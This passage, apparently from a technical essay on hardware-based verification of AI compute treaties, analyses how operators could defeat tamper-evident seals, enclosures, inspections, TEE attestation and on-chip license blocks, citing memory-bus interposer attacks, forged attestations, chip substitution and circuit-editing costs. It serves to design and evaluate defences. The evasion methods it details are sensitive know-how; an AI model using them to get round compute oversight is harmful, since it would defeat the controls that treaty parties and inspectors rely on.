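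Validation is also slow. The ENFORCER R2 was already awaiting review in September 2025, according to sec-certs' *ENFORCER R2* page, and received its certificate 14 months later. If a treaty required validated enclosures, a similar wait would take up much of the time when an accelerator is most valuable. The signatories could arrange a faster process, or validate one enclosure that fits several generations of accelerator. The second option would favor a standard tray or rack over an enclosure designed for each chip.

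### Keys that left through the software

Petrie and Aarne note that someone had broken an older IBM coprocessor. In the documented case, the attack on the 4758 went through its software interface and left the enclosure untouched.

Most owners of the 4758 used it to run CCA, an IBM banking application that accepted commands from the card's host computer. Anderson and his colleague Mike Bond discovered that a programmer with access to that computer could make the card reveal PINs or keys by sending it a series of commands. The card's operating system had a mathematical proof of correctness, but the flaws were in the set of commands that the application accepted. Many of those commands existed only for compatibility with older equipment. Visa also required new operations from time to time, which introduced new weaknesses into every bank's modules. Anderson thought most competing products were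 worse than the 4758.

A guarantee processor would have a similar problem. It has to accept firmware updates, licenses, lists of approved devices and requests for attestation, all arriving over a network that the operator controls. Each change to the rules could also add a command that interacts badly with an older one. An interface with a few fixed functions would be safer, but would lose some of the flexibility that distinguishes flexHEG from a simple off-switch or counter.

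Other security modules have failed in the same way. In 2019 Gabriel Campana and Jean-Baptiste Bédrune found a flaw in a Gemalto module without risking any hardware, by testing the software emulator that the manufacturer supplied to developers. They then confirmed it on a real device, where it let them install their own permanent firmware and extract all the secrets. An operator could repeat this kind of attack on every device with the same firmware, so it would suit one who needs thousands of accelerators much better than breaking enclosures one at a time.

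Some manufacturers now use two interfaces, a small internal one that they try to keep secure and an external one that follows industry standards. Designers have to anticipate harmful combinations of commands and block them in the software between the two. Many banks also put firewalls in front of their modules. That works when the owner wants to protect the module, but an operator trying to cheat would remove the firewall.

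### The maintenance engineer

Early security modules had switches that cut power to the key memory when someone opened the lid, so bank staff had to reload the keys after each repair. Later models added light sensors and tilt switches, but a dishonest maintenance engineer could disable the sensors on one visit and take the keys on the next.

Manufacturers solved this by leaving nothing inside the enclosure that needed servicing. In a talk on tamper resistance, Anderson explained that the 4758's batteries were outside the protected core, so engineers had no reason to open it. The card could therefore treat any entry as an attack and erase its keys.

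This solution would be hard to apply to an accelerator enclosure, because many of the parts that need repair would be inside it. The closest equivalent would be to permanently seal only the parts that must be protected from spying or tampering in a core, and leave pumps, power supplies and network cables outside. But the path between the accelerator and the guarantee processor would have to stay within the core, so the accelerator would be sealed in too, and accelerators also fail. When one did, operators would have to replace the entire core and send the old one to a supervised repair shop.

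Supervision has also worked poorly. Banks divided master keys among several employees so that no one person could steal them, but managers often gave all the parts to the engineer to save trouble. One dishonest engineer had them type the keys into a laptop that recorded every keystroke. Banks also sent guards to accompany engineers, though Anderson doubts that a minimum-wage guard can tell whether a specialist is repairing an unfamiliar machine or sabotaging it. The inspectors in a shared repair shop would need enough expertise to judge the work and an incentive to take the tedious parts seriously.

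### Payment terminals with a gap in the boundary

The card industry requires payment terminals, which read customers' cards and PINs in shops, to resist tampering. In *Thinking inside the box*, Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson (2008) examined two widely used, certified models and found that someone with basic technical skills and inexpensive equipment could collect card details and PINs from both.

The individual protections mostly worked as intended, but the connection between the card and the terminal's processor carried useful data without adequate protection. An attacker who tapped it did not need to defeat the sensors around the processor. Drimer and colleagues blamed poor integration of the physical barriers, the encryption and the procedures for handling the terminals. Encrypting the data on the connection would have protected it even if an attacker reached the wire.

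The same mistake is possible in an enclosed accelerator. Even a Level 4 enclosure would achieve little if the wire from a power sensor ran outside it, so designers need to trace every signal that affects the final report and check where the operator could reach it.

In *Failures of Tamper-Proofing in PIN Entry Devices* (2009), a later article on the same research, Drimer and colleagues attribute the ease of the attacks both to the terminals' design and to the process that certified them. Manufacturers typically choose and pay the laboratory that evaluates their product, and they want a certificate quickly. A laboratory known for finding serious flaws may lose customers. Much of the cost of a weak terminal can fall on shops or cardholders who had no part in choosing the laboratory.

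For governance hardware, the party that depends on the device should choose at least one evaluator. Two rival states could each appoint a laboratory and give it unrestricted access to samples. This would remove the commercial incentive for leniency, but each state would learn about weaknesses it might want to keep for its own use. Bounties for outside researchers might help, since they would earn more by reporting a flaw than by staying silent.

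### What seals have achieved

In the 1990s, a team led by Roger Johnston at Los Alamos National Laboratory tested 94 kinds of tamper-evident seal, including electronic ones. Some were commercial and some were developed by the US government. The team defeated all 94 with quick, cheap, low-tech methods. Defeating a seal means opening it and then closing or replacing it without anyone noticing. Expensive seals were not reliably more secure. The team thought that small changes to many of the seals, or to how people used them, would greatly improve them.

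The testers were skilled and could choose their methods and practice in advance, so these results show what was possible against the seals of that period, not how often real attackers succeed. An operator planning to cheat could prepare in the same way, which makes the results more relevant to governance hardware than to the seal on a shipping container that a thief sees once. The lack of a clear link with price also suggests that a data center should not assume that an electronic seal is better than a simple one. Anderson quotes Johnston's remark that careful thought about a security device is "inversely proportional to the amount of high-technology it uses".

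Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that some Cold War seals can apparently be broken, but they argue that an operator would still find it difficult to defeat the seals on a large fraction of a data center's accelerators without someone noticing. The main obstacle would be avoiding detection by cameras, inspectors and potential whistleblowers, rather than the time required. If 6,500 accelerators were sealed in trays of four, one practiced person spending five minutes on each of the 1,625 seals would need about 135 hours, or less than a month of ordinary working days. Altering the electronics behind the seals would take longer.

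### How nuclear inspectors combine seals with other checks

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has long used seals to help check that states do not divert uranium or plutonium from civilian sites to weapons. Its inspectors start with the operator's own accounts, then count items and measure samples to see whether the accounts are correct. Seals on containers, and cameras in storage and transfer areas, help inspectors confirm that nothing has changed between visits, so they do not have to measure everything again.

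The agency's traditional metal seal has unique marks inside. Inspectors record the marks before attaching the seal, and later remove it and send it to headquarters for comparison. Other seals use optical fibers or electronics, so inspectors can check them on site or read a record of each opening. For material that would be very hard to measure again, such as spent fuel in a closed storage cask, the agency can use two independent systems so that no single fault or trick would defeat both. A data center could likewise pair a seal with a camera, which would show someone replacing the seal even if the copy were perfect.

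Petrie and Aarne think such methods would be fairly simple to adapt, partly because data centers usually have cameras already. But those cameras belong to the operator, who could edit the recordings or point the cameras elsewhere. Inspectors would need cameras in sealed housings that sign their images with keys the operator cannot access. These cameras would also need to cover the aisles where technicians remove trays, which the operator might resist to protect commercial or military secrets.

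Seals are less useful for accelerators than for nuclear material. Inspectors who find a broken seal on a plutonium container can weigh and measure the plutonium again. If they find one on an accelerator, they cannot recover an accurate count of its past operations by examining the chip. They would have to reconstruct its history from other evidence, such as power records or the traffic that neighboring devices recorded.

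Technicians also disturb accelerators much more often than they would disturb a sealed cask. Even if only one in ten of the hardware faults estimated for a site with 100,000 accelerators required opening an enclosure, there would be about 1,400 openings a year. Each would require a new seal and a trustworthy record of the repair.

In December 2002, North Korea openly removed seals and disabled cameras at its Yongbyon nuclear complex, then expelled the inspectors. Other governments knew almost immediately, as the seals were meant to ensure, but the seals could not keep the facilities shut, and North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006. A state that broke the seals on its accelerators could start a forbidden training run the same day, so other governments would have less time to respond than they had with North Korea.

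Seals also protect only what inspectors know about. Before 1991, Iraq carried out much of its secret nuclear weapons work at sites it had not declared to the IAEA. Smuggled or unregistered accelerators would pose the same problem, however good the seals on registered ones.

### How many devices to inspect

Random inspection can make up for imperfect seals, within limits. In the formula used earlier, *f* is the fraction of devices altered and *p* is the probability of recognizing an altered one, so a single inspection exposes the operator with probability *pf*. If the inspections are independent, the chance that *n* of them all miss is (1 − *pf*)^*n*.

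With 1 percent of devices altered and 300 inspections, an inspector who recognizes every altered device has about a 5 percent chance of missing the tampering altogether. An inspector who recognizes only half of them has a 22 percent chance. The table gives the number of inspections needed for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one altered device:

| Share of devices altered | Inspector recognizes all | Recognizes half | Recognizes a tenth |
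|---|---|---|---|
| 6.5% | 45 | 91 | 460 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 | 2,995 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 | 29,956 |

If the share of altered accelerators stays the same, 300 inspections are about as informative at a site with a million accelerators as at one with 100,000. However, an operator who needs a fixed number of altered accelerators can hide them among more unaltered ones at a larger site. The 6,500 needed for the example training run would be 6.5 percent of the accelerators at the smaller site but only 0.65 percent at the larger, so inspectors would need about ten times as many inspections.

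The formula assumes that each inspection is an independent chance to recognize tampering, which is unrealistic if the operator uses the same technique on every device. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the inspectors' method can detect the technique at all. If it can, 300 inspections have a 5 percent chance of missing the tampering, but if it can't, they will always miss it. The overall chance of missing it is then about 52 percent, rather than the 22 percent the formula gives, and more inspections with the same method can't bring it below 50 percent. Inspectors would do better to use several methods and take some devices apart in a laboratory than to look at more seals.

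Advance notice can also defeat random selection. An operator who knows which trays the inspectors will choose can replace them with untampered ones. The inspectors therefore need to choose the trays themselves, at short notice, and stop all movement of trays until they have finished. They also have to confirm each device's identity, or the operator could present the same untampered tray several times under different labels.

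Inspectors cannot examine devices that the operator reports as lost or destroyed. If an operator altered 1,000 accelerators and reported them all as scrapped, inspectors who randomly sampled the rest would find none of the altered devices. Inspectors could require the remains of every scrapped device and investigate sites with unusually high losses. These checks would be harder after a fire or an explosive tamper response, which might leave little to identify.

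Inspectors also need to draw their sample from the whole site, even though examining many devices in one place would save time. Suppose an operator with ten equal halls puts all its altered accelerators in one of them. If the inspectors choose a single hall at random and examine 300 devices there, they have a 90 percent chance of choosing the wrong hall and finding nothing.

Inspections are more likely to miss tampering if the operator can reverse it. An inspector who examines 25 devices a month examines 300 in a year. But if the operator alters 1 percent of its accelerators for a three-month training run and then restores them without a trace, only the 75 inspections made during those months can detect the tampering. Even if the inspector recognizes every altered device they examine, the chance of missing the tampering is 47 percent, compared with 5 percent if the alterations last all year.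 A seal that permanently records each opening would help, as long as the operator could not replace the seal.

Finally, ordinary work damages seals. If it breaks or scratches the seals on 1 percent of devices, 300 inspections will find about three suspicious devices at a site where nobody has cheated. An operator who had altered another 1 percent would raise the expected number to about six, which could easily happen by chance. The inspectors would have to open the suspicious devices and look for altered electronics, or keep repair records good enough to account for every damaged seal.

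## Demonstrated physical attacks and defenses built into the chip

Today's AI servers have no tamper-sensing enclosure, so anyone who opens the case can reach the circuit boards. In 2025 researchers used such access to defeat the protected modes of Intel and AMD server processors, with equipment costing between about 50 euros and $1,000. One team also got a machine to pass Nvidia's attestation check while running workloads without any protection.

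### Attacks on the memory bus

In its protected mode, a server processor encrypts the data it writes to its memory modules, so an operator who taps the connection should learn nothing. The 2025 attacks used an interposer to tap this connection, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot (Schneier, *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, 2025).

Current Intel and AMD server processors encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data written to the same address produces the same ciphertext. Someone watching the bus can recognize when a value repeats at that address, even without being able to decrypt it. *TEE Anchor* (2026) identifies this as a major cause of two of the attacks, Battering RAM and TEE.fail.

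| Attack | Disclosed | Memory | Equipment | What it reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | September 2025 | DDR4 | Under 50 euros | Data in the protected modes of Intel and AMD servers, including Intel attestation keys |
| WireTap | September 2025 | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | An Intel attestation key, in under 45 minutes |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | An Intel attestation key, in about 15 minutes, and signing keys from a protected AMD machine |
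| DDRop | September 2026 | DDR5 | Low-cost | Forged Intel attestations and interference with protected AMD machines |

Researchers at KU Leuven built Battering RAM with colleagues in Birmingham, and the price given for it is KU Leuven's. Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue developed WireTap and TEE.fail. Earlier work had put the cost of tapping a memory bus at around $170,000, but in *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) used secondhand equipment that they say a hobbyist could buy and assemble. The times in the table are from *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer at Ritual, a blockchain company that relies on TEEs.

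In 2025, equipment for tapping DDR5, the newer type of memory, was still bulky. It also slowed the memory down, which could reveal the attack. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) presents a compact board that runs at full speed and takes minutes to install. The board drops some writes, so the processor reads old data as if it were new.

The missing protection is freshness, an assurance that encrypted data is current. An older Intel design for PCs changed its encryption with every write, but it covered at most 512 megabytes of memory, and servers need up to a terabyte. If a processor kept an 8-byte counter for every 64-byte block, a terabyte of memory would need 125 gigabytes of counters, which would need protection too. Intel discontinued the older design, partly because of its performance. Intel has indicated that no microcode update can change the encryption in current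 processors, so Chuang and colleagues expect these attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

A guarantee processor would probably need little enough memory to use the older method. The list of a million contributing devices described earlier would take about 30 megabytes, and the keys and firmware need not take much more. A designer might fit all of this on the chip, so that it would never cross a memory bus.

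### Outside the threat model

Intel (2025) considers interposer attacks outside the scope of its memory encryption and did not plan to issue a CVE, the public identifier for a security flaw. It recommends an optional integrity mode against attacks like Battering RAM. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) takes the same position on the later TEE.fail attack. AMD planned no mitigations for the attacks covered in its *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025) and *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). It has made at least one exception, in *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, by offering updates against an attack that requires physical access, although it considers that attack out of scope too.

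*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) lists among Nvidia's goals that interposers on memory buses "cannot leak data or code". But a protected Hopper or Blackwell GPU works with an Intel or AMD processor, and Nvidia leaves the security of that processor's memory to its manufacturer. Intel and AMD exclude interposer attacks from their threat models, which leaves a gap in the protection Nvidia aims for. Nvidia nevertheless advertises protection "even from the host infrastructure provider".

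According to KU Leuven's announcement, someone with access to a server's motherboard could carry out Battering RAM without leaving a trace. The Ritual engineer calls interposer attacks "loud" because an intruder in a large cloud data center would have to get past armed guards, and several people would know about it. Both can be right, but guards offer no protection when the attacker is the operator they work for. The attack would then stay secret unless an employee talked.

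Even a modest enclosure would help considerably against the known interposer attacks. The attacker has to open the case and fit a circuit board into a memory socket, which requires a far larger opening than the 0.3-millimeter holes that the best meshes detect.

### Why a forged attestation matters more than a leaked secret

Most customers of confidential computing worry about leaked data. An operator under a training limit already knows its own data, so a leak to the operator does no harm unless it exposes another party's model weights. The government in the running example faces a greater risk from the forged reports that a stolen key makes possible.

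*Intel SGX seems dead for blockchain applications* quotes the WireTap researchers, who used their attack to break the security of real blockchain software, including Secret Network. The TEE.fail team signed a report full of nonsensical measurements, and it passed verification at Intel's highest trust level.

A stolen key also casts doubt on every report signed with it since the theft, and the inspectors may not know when the theft happened. If they accept any report with a valid signature, the operator can forge reports for a whole data center with one stolen key. The operator needs more keys if the inspectors keep a register and expect a report from each server. With eight accelerators to a server, it would have to attack about 813 servers to misreport the work of 6,500 accelerators. At 15 minutes each, the attacks would take one technician roughly 200 hours, or five working weeks, plus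 the time to open and close the machines.

The remaining defense is to trust only machines held by someone trustworthy. Chuang and colleagues suggest checking that a processor is in a secure data center, or accepting only listed processors. Intel has proposed a Platform Ownership Endorsement, in which a data-center company would sign a statement that it controls a particular machine. This suits a customer who trusts the company. In governance, the company itself might be the attacker, so someone else would have to sign, such as an inspector who has just sealed the server, and the value of the signature would depend on the seal.

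An operator may not need physical access to attack the chip. *Mior* (2026) describes a software-only attack on AMD's protected mode that can read protected memory and forge valid attestations. The attacker must control the software that manages the server's virtual machines, as an operator does. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports a software attack on AMD's EPYC Milan processors that extracts the root secret behind their attestation keys. A patch can fix the vulnerability, but an operator who has already copied the secret will still have it.

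### Passing off one chip as another

Chuang and colleagues passed Nvidia's check with a genuine attestation from a GPU in a different computer. They forged an Intel attestation to make that GPU look like their own, although it was not the one running the workload.

In chip substitution, an operator replaces a genuine component with an altered one or passes off one device as another. The operator could keep a few compliant accelerators to answer inspectors' requests while thousands of others ran a forbidden job. It could also leave a decoy accelerator connected to the guarantee processor and move the real one elsewhere, or replace the guarantee processor with a computer that held the extracted key.

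Attestation protocols can have a similar weakness. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports on a study led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, which tested seven ways of tying an attestation to the network connection it is meant to authenticate. With all seven, a client could verify a genuine server and then send its data to a malicious one.

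The best defense without an enclosure is for devices to authenticate each other and encrypt their traffic. If the guarantee processor encrypts every instruction for one accelerator, a substitute without the key cannot use them. However, someone who extracts the genuine chip's key can give it to the substitute. According to ServeTheHome, AMD listed device substitution, tapped circuit-board traces and swapped accelerator cards among the threats to its Versal Premium Gen 2 platform at the Hot Chips conference in 2026. Its defenses included encrypted links and memory.

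Newer racks also make a physical swap easier, which helps with repairs but would also help a dishonest operator. The compute trays in Nvidia's Vera Rubin rack have no internal cables or hoses, and technicians can replace them without interrupting the rack's work. An enclosure would keep the accelerator and guarantee processor together, and a broken seal or tamper alarm would reveal an attempt to separate them.

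### The board, the package and the die

An attacker can work on the circuit board, on a chip still in its package, or on the bare silicon. The equipment and skill needed generally increase in that order.

| Depth | Demonstrated result | What an enclosure adds | Defense without an enclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board and buses | Forged Intel attestations, and one computer's GPU report used for another | A barrier around memory, links and connectors | Authenticated devices and encryption with freshness |
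| Packaged chip | Control of AMD's security processor through its supply voltage | Distance from instruments, and a clean power supply if the regulators are inside | Glitch detectors, repeated checks and random timing |
| Exposed die | Decrypted data read through the back of an AMD chip | Detection, and perhaps erasure or destruction, before the chip reaches a laboratory | Sensors bonded to the die, no stored secrets, redundant circuits |

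An attacker can make a chip malfunction by briefly disturbing its power, or learn about its secrets by measuring its power consumption or radio emissions. Tom's Hardware's *Another AMD Zen 'Secure Encrypted Virtualization' Vulnerability Demonstrated by Researchers* describes how a team led by Robert Buhren used voltage changes, without relying on any other flaw, to run its own code on the security processor inside AMD's chips. According to *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, attacks on memory generally demand less of the attacker than this kind of fault injection.

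An enclosure around the chip is only a partial defense because the operator supplies the power. The enclosure would also need to contain the voltage regulators and filter the incoming power, as IBM's coprocessor did. Without an enclosure, designers can make the chip repeat important checks at unpredictable times and add circuits that detect abnormal voltages.

An attacker who removes a chip's packaging, known as decapping, can read signals and stored data or alter the circuits. AMD's *Optical Side-Channel Probing of the Internal Configuration Access Port* (2026) reports that a researcher read decrypted data through the back of an AMD chip without touching the silicon. The work required specialized failure-analysis equipment and unrestricted access to the die. AMD says this attack is outside its threat model and suggests that customers at high risk consider "tamper-evident or tamper-responsive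 enclosures".

Connections between pieces of silicon in the same package can also be vulnerable. AMD (2025) acknowledges that, in some multi-die chips, someone who takes the package apart can read unencrypted configuration data passing between the dies. AI accelerators also rely on the package to keep data private. Nvidia leaves the memory in its GPU packages unencrypted because, in the company's words as quoted by Chugh, it "is considered secure against everyday physical attack tools". Being inside the package protects the memory from the 2025 interposers, which attach to separate memory modules, but gives less assurance against a state that has a laboratory and wants to copy a model's weights.

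If an operator gets a working chip to a laboratory without tripping the enclosure, only the defenses built into the silicon remain.

### Encryption across Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks

Nvidia has extended its link encryption with each generation. Hopper GPUs, such as the H100, encrypt their traffic with the main processor but not their NVLink traffic with one another. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, Blackwell also encrypts NVLink traffic for protected groups of up to eight GPUs. The Vera Rubin rack, which Nvidia says is now in full production, extends the protection to all 72 of its GPUs.

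Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that on the earlier generations, the processor and GPU each count the messages they exchange, and the count changes how the sender encrypts each one, so identical messages look different. The receiver rejects a replayed message because its own count has advanced. A tag on each message reveals any alteration. The counters give the link the freshness that server memory lacks, with much less overhead, because each end needs only a counter for the link instead of one for every block of memory.

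Nvidia's *Inside the NVIDIA Vera Rubin Platform* (2026) lists the new rack's encrypted links as PCIe, NVLink and the direct connections among processors and GPUs. The list omits the connection between each Vera processor and its own memory, which holds up to 1.5 terabytes on separate modules. VentureBeat's reference to "every bus" may include this connection. But the servers attacked in 2025 also encrypted their memory, so an inspector would need to know whether Vera's encryption is deterministic and whether it provides freshness.

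The rack's encryption hides the work of the tenant, the customer whose work is running, from the host. An AI company that trains models in its own data center is both tenant and host, so the encryption does not restrain it. The confidential mode could also hinder an inspector. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that Hopper and Blackwell GPUs turn off their performance counters in this mode, because a spy could use them to infer what the chip is doing. Petrie and Aarne want a guarantee processor to read those counters, among other measurements. Nvidia would need to offer a mode in which only the guarantee processor can read them.

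The encryption may also hide less than it appears to. Gu and colleagues found that Nvidia's driver encrypts the contents of the commands it exchanges with the GPU's management processor, but not the data that describes the command queue. They concluded that Nvidia's confidential mode protects bulk data but "not always the context around it".

Link encryption is still the most useful chip-level defense available against cheap attacks, because it leaves an attacker who taps a cable or connector with almost nothing useful. It fails if an operator extracts the keys from the silicon or finds a firmware flaw that reveals them.

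### A sensor die over the back of the chip

In November 2026 AMD announced a line of Versal chips designed to resist attacks on bare silicon. *AMD launches tamper-resistant Versal chips for security* (Sugue, 2026) describes a second die with sensors that AMD bonds over the entire back of the main one. If someone removes or tampers with the protective die, the chip will not start. AMD says no other chip of this general type, which customers can reprogram at the hardware level, has built-in protection against attacks from the back.

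The chips also have a new voltage-glitch detector that works differently from the existing one. Together, the two detectors cover disturbances to two power lines at once. Another sensor monitors the aging of memory elements to further protect keys. This may help with the problem Anderson described, in which memory that has held the same key for years retains a trace of it.

Silicon is a promising material for a sensor on the hot side of an accelerator, where a plastic film would trap too much heat. It conducts heat several hundred times better than plastic, at about 150 watts per meter per degree, so a 0.1-millimeter layer on an H100 would add less than 1°C. Even a die as thick as a standard wafer would add only about 4°C, not counting imperfect contact between the layers. The sensors would still have to work reliably at high temperatures, and an accelerator would need a protective die several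 centimeters across.

One of these chips might serve as a guarantee processor before anyone builds a protected accelerator. Petrie and Aarne suggest 1/192 of a Blackwell's computing power, which is about 52 trillion operations a second based on Nvidia's figure for 4-bit arithmetic. The largest Versal part performs up to 369 trillion 8-bit operations a second. But a rival state would have little reason to trust a complex commercial product from one American company.

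Outside laboratories have not yet been able to test the protection, because AMD expects to ship the first samples in the second half of 2027 and start production in the first half of 2028. It is also unclear how the chip responds if someone damages the protective die while it is running. A chip that only refused to restart would not protect a key that the attacker had already read.

### Off-switches throughout the chip

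The sensor die is meant to keep attackers away from the silicon, while Petrie's off-switch design is meant to make the chip unmanageably laborious to alter if they reach it. Thousands of security blocks would each control an operation the chip needs, such as addition or data routing.

1. When the chip powers on, every block has a usage allowance of zero, so the operations it controls do not work.
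2. Each block generates a random 128-bit number and sends it, through the chip's owner, to an outside authority.
3. The authority signs a license for that number and returns it.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key wired permanently into the circuit, then increases its allowance.
5. The allowance falls with each operation, and the block stops working when it reaches zero.

An old license is very unlikely ever to match a new number. Suppose a million chips, each with 10,000 blocks, needed two licenses per block every day for five years. A new number would then have about a 1 in 10^25 chance of matching any of the roughly 36 trillion earlier ones.

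Petrie estimates that a block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would use up to 400 million, which is 0.5 percent of the 80 billion transistors in an H100 and about 0.1 percent of the 336 billion in a Rubin GPU.

The blocks in the main design contain no secrets, because the key they hold is public. Reading the bare die would gain an attacker nothing, so the only way to use the chip without a license would be to defeat the blocks. This is a considerable advantage over an attestation key, which an attacker needs to read only once. The authority's private key must stay secret, because a thief who got it could issue unlimited licenses. Petrie suggests requiring several independent parties to sign and using different keys for different batches of chips.

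If all the blocks were identical, an attacker who found an error in the signature check or a way to control the random numbers could defeat every one of them. Petrie therefore proposes mixing several designs in one chip, including some that use different cryptography and some that use none. In one version without cryptography, the block and the authority share 10,000 secret bits, and each license reveals 50 of them. After five years of monthly licenses, an attacker who had saved them all would know at most half of the bits and would have to guess about 25 for a new license. With a delay of one second per attempt, this would take about a year. But that version stores secrets on the chip, so an attacker could again benefit from reading the die.

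An attacker might also defeat the blocks in only part of a chip. A Rubin GPU has 224 similar computing units, and modified software might be able to use only the units whose blocks the attacker had defeated. Petrie proposes examining the chip's layout to make sure that every route for data and computation passes through several blocks.

Limits that chipmakers build in for commercial reasons have often failed. In a September talk, *FACEB13D exploit*, Krohn (2026) announced that a team had unlocked the full computing performance and 64 gigabytes of memory on the Nvidia CMP 170HX, a restricted relative of the A100 accelerator. Nvidia did not protect that card with thousands of independent blocks, so the result does not refute Petrie's design, but it suggests that a built-in restriction will attract skilled people who want the performance it blocks.

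### Can an attacker edit the circuits?

Petrie argues that circuit editing would be difficult on leading AI chips. Their features are smaller than the resolution of the most common focused ion beams used for editing, and an attacker would need to make thousands of precise edits to every chip. If designers put the security circuits right beside the circuits they control, each edit would also risk damaging something the chip needs.

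The argument from size is the weakest of the three. Even the most tightly packed wires on a "7-nanometer" chip are around 40 nanometers apart from center to center, since the name of a manufacturing process is not a measurement. Petrie's comparison also uses the most common instruments, and a state could buy or develop better ones.

The usual objection to on-chip shields is that they often leave the back of the die unprotected. Wiring layers cover the front of a chip, and a designer can use some of them as a shield, but the back is plain silicon. Accelerators typically sit face down in their packages with the back toward the cooler, so an attacker who removes the cooler and lid reaches the back first. AMD has decided to cover the entire back of its new Versal chips, which suggests that it takes attacks from this side seriously.

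The demonstration in AMD's advisory supports only part of the objection. The researcher used an Artix-7, an older-generation chip with much larger features than a current accelerator. Light that can pass through silicon has a wavelength of more than 1,000 nanometers, which makes it difficult to distinguish individual transistors on the newest chips. The attack read data but did not change any circuits. It is a warning for designs that keep an attestation key on the chip, but Petrie's main design has no key to read.

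Redundancy is a stronger defense than small size, provided that every block needs a separate edit. If an attacker had to edit 5,000 blocks and each edit succeeded 99.9 percent of the time, all the edits would succeed on fewer than 1 chip in 100. At 99.99 percent, they would all succeed on about 61 in 100. The result therefore depends heavily on the error rate, which nobody has published for this kind of work. Redundancy is also a weaker defense if the blocks share anything, such as a power line or a reset signal, that would let an attacker disable many of them together.

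Petrie's main threat model is a secret billion-dollar project by a non-state group to unlock at least 10,000 chips. He treats defending against a state that openly unlocks its own chips as a more ambitious goal.

A chipmaker could test much of this without redesigning an accelerator. It could make a test chip with a few hundred blocks on a current manufacturing process, then give samples and the complete layout to a laboratory with the best editing equipment. The laboratory would edit the chip from both sides of the die and record how long each edit took and how often edits damaged the chip.

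## Estimates of what it would cost to defeat an enclosure

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of what it would cost to open a tamper-responsive enclosure around an AI accelerator and get a working chip out. Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat the best enclosures now available, but they find it difficult to estimate the cost of defeating each additional device. The makers' secrecy about their defenses makes estimating harder. This secrecy also makes the first successful attack more expensive, but it does much less to protect later devices.

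Most existing cost figures are for unprotected hardware. Jonathan Happel of the enclosure company TamperSec gave one figure on LessWrong. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (Li, 2025) estimates the cost of copying an AI model out of a chip with the model built into its wiring. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorts attackers into three tiers but gives no dollar amounts for them.

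| Source | Figure | Number of devices | Reading or altering | Enclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happel | Probably under $1,000 per circuit edit | One chip | Altering | None |
| Li | $500,000 to $2 million for equipment, or $5,000 to $10,000 a day to rent it | One chip, to learn its design | Reading | None |
| Li | About $70,000 for equipment to measure power use and radio emissions | One chip | Reading | None |
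| The 2025 memory-bus attacks | Under 50 euros to under $1,000 for equipment | One server at a time | Reading data and keys | None |
| Petrie | $1 billion, an assumed budget | At least 10,000 chips | Altering | Optional |
| Ansari | No amount, but "economically implausible" | Thousands of chips | Both | With and without |

### The price of a circuit edit

Happel thought altering a chip would probably cost less than $1,000, which was less than people assumed. He was responding to the idea that governance circuits inside the accelerator might make a separate enclosure unnecessary, because even a state would struggle to alter the chip without breaking it. University laboratories rent out focused ion beams for $100 to $350 an hour, and one charges $165 an hour for staff to do the work. Happel said a single modification takes less than an hour, plus about a day of preparation for someone working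 on only one chip.

The rental price is believable, since Anderson gives a similar one, but the total is low for a single chip. Eight hours of preparation at $165 an hour would cost $1,320 before the edit began. An attacker could bring the cost below $1,000 by using cheaper labor or preparing many chips at once, and someone who wanted thousands of accelerators would presumably do both.

Other participants questioned whether the figure applied to an accelerator. In the paper Happel cited, researchers read stored data from a Raspberry Pi microcontroller, a far simpler chip, and did not alter the chip. Happel agreed, but replied that laboratories use the same machine to read data and to alter chips. That supports his hourly rate but is little evidence of how many chips would survive. An ion beam damages an area wider than its target, and on an advanced chip that area may include circuits the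 attacker needs.

Happel and Petrie also disagree about whether gallium beams, the common kind, can edit the smallest features on advanced chips. Happel wrote that they can edit features down to about 7 nanometers, and he put the H100's smallest features at 9 to 12 nanometers, a number he got from the AI model Claude. Petrie argues that features on the most advanced chips are finer than most gallium instruments can resolve. According to Happel, helium beams can edit features down to 1 or 2 nanometers but cost three to five times as much, which would bring an hour's rental to between $300 and $1,750. He also wrongly described the H100 as a 3-nanometer chip. TSMC makes it on its 4N process, which belongs to the older 5-nanometer generation. The mistake makes his case look slightly weaker than it is, because the older generation has larger features.

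The most serious objection was about the number of chips and edits required. A large training run would need thousands of altered chips to work in a data center for weeks without further attention. Accelerators have more than 15 layers of wiring, so a designer could spread the checks over the whole chip and force an attacker to make many edits. Happel's estimate, which covers one edit, may be about right for a chip with a single vulnerable circuit, but Petrie's off-switch has thousands of separate blocks. At $1,000 each, 5,000 edits would cost $5 million per chip.

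Happel called editing the silicon the most advanced attack he could think of. He thought it would be simpler to read the chip's authentication key, or to replace a separate security chip on the circuit board with a counterfeit. An attacker will normally take the cheapest route, so the price of an edit matters only after the designers have blocked the easier attacks. That price may also rise, because Happel would work from the back of the chip, and he had heard that manufacturers might move power lines there within two to six years.

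Happel has a commercial interest in this estimate, because customers have more reason to buy TamperSec's enclosures if they believe a chip cannot protect itself. His estimate may still be right, but his interest is a reason to want a second one. He wrote that he was mentoring a project to calculate more accurate costs for particular attacks and expected a paper within two to three months. No such paper seems to have appeared, at least not prominently.

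### The cost of learning a design

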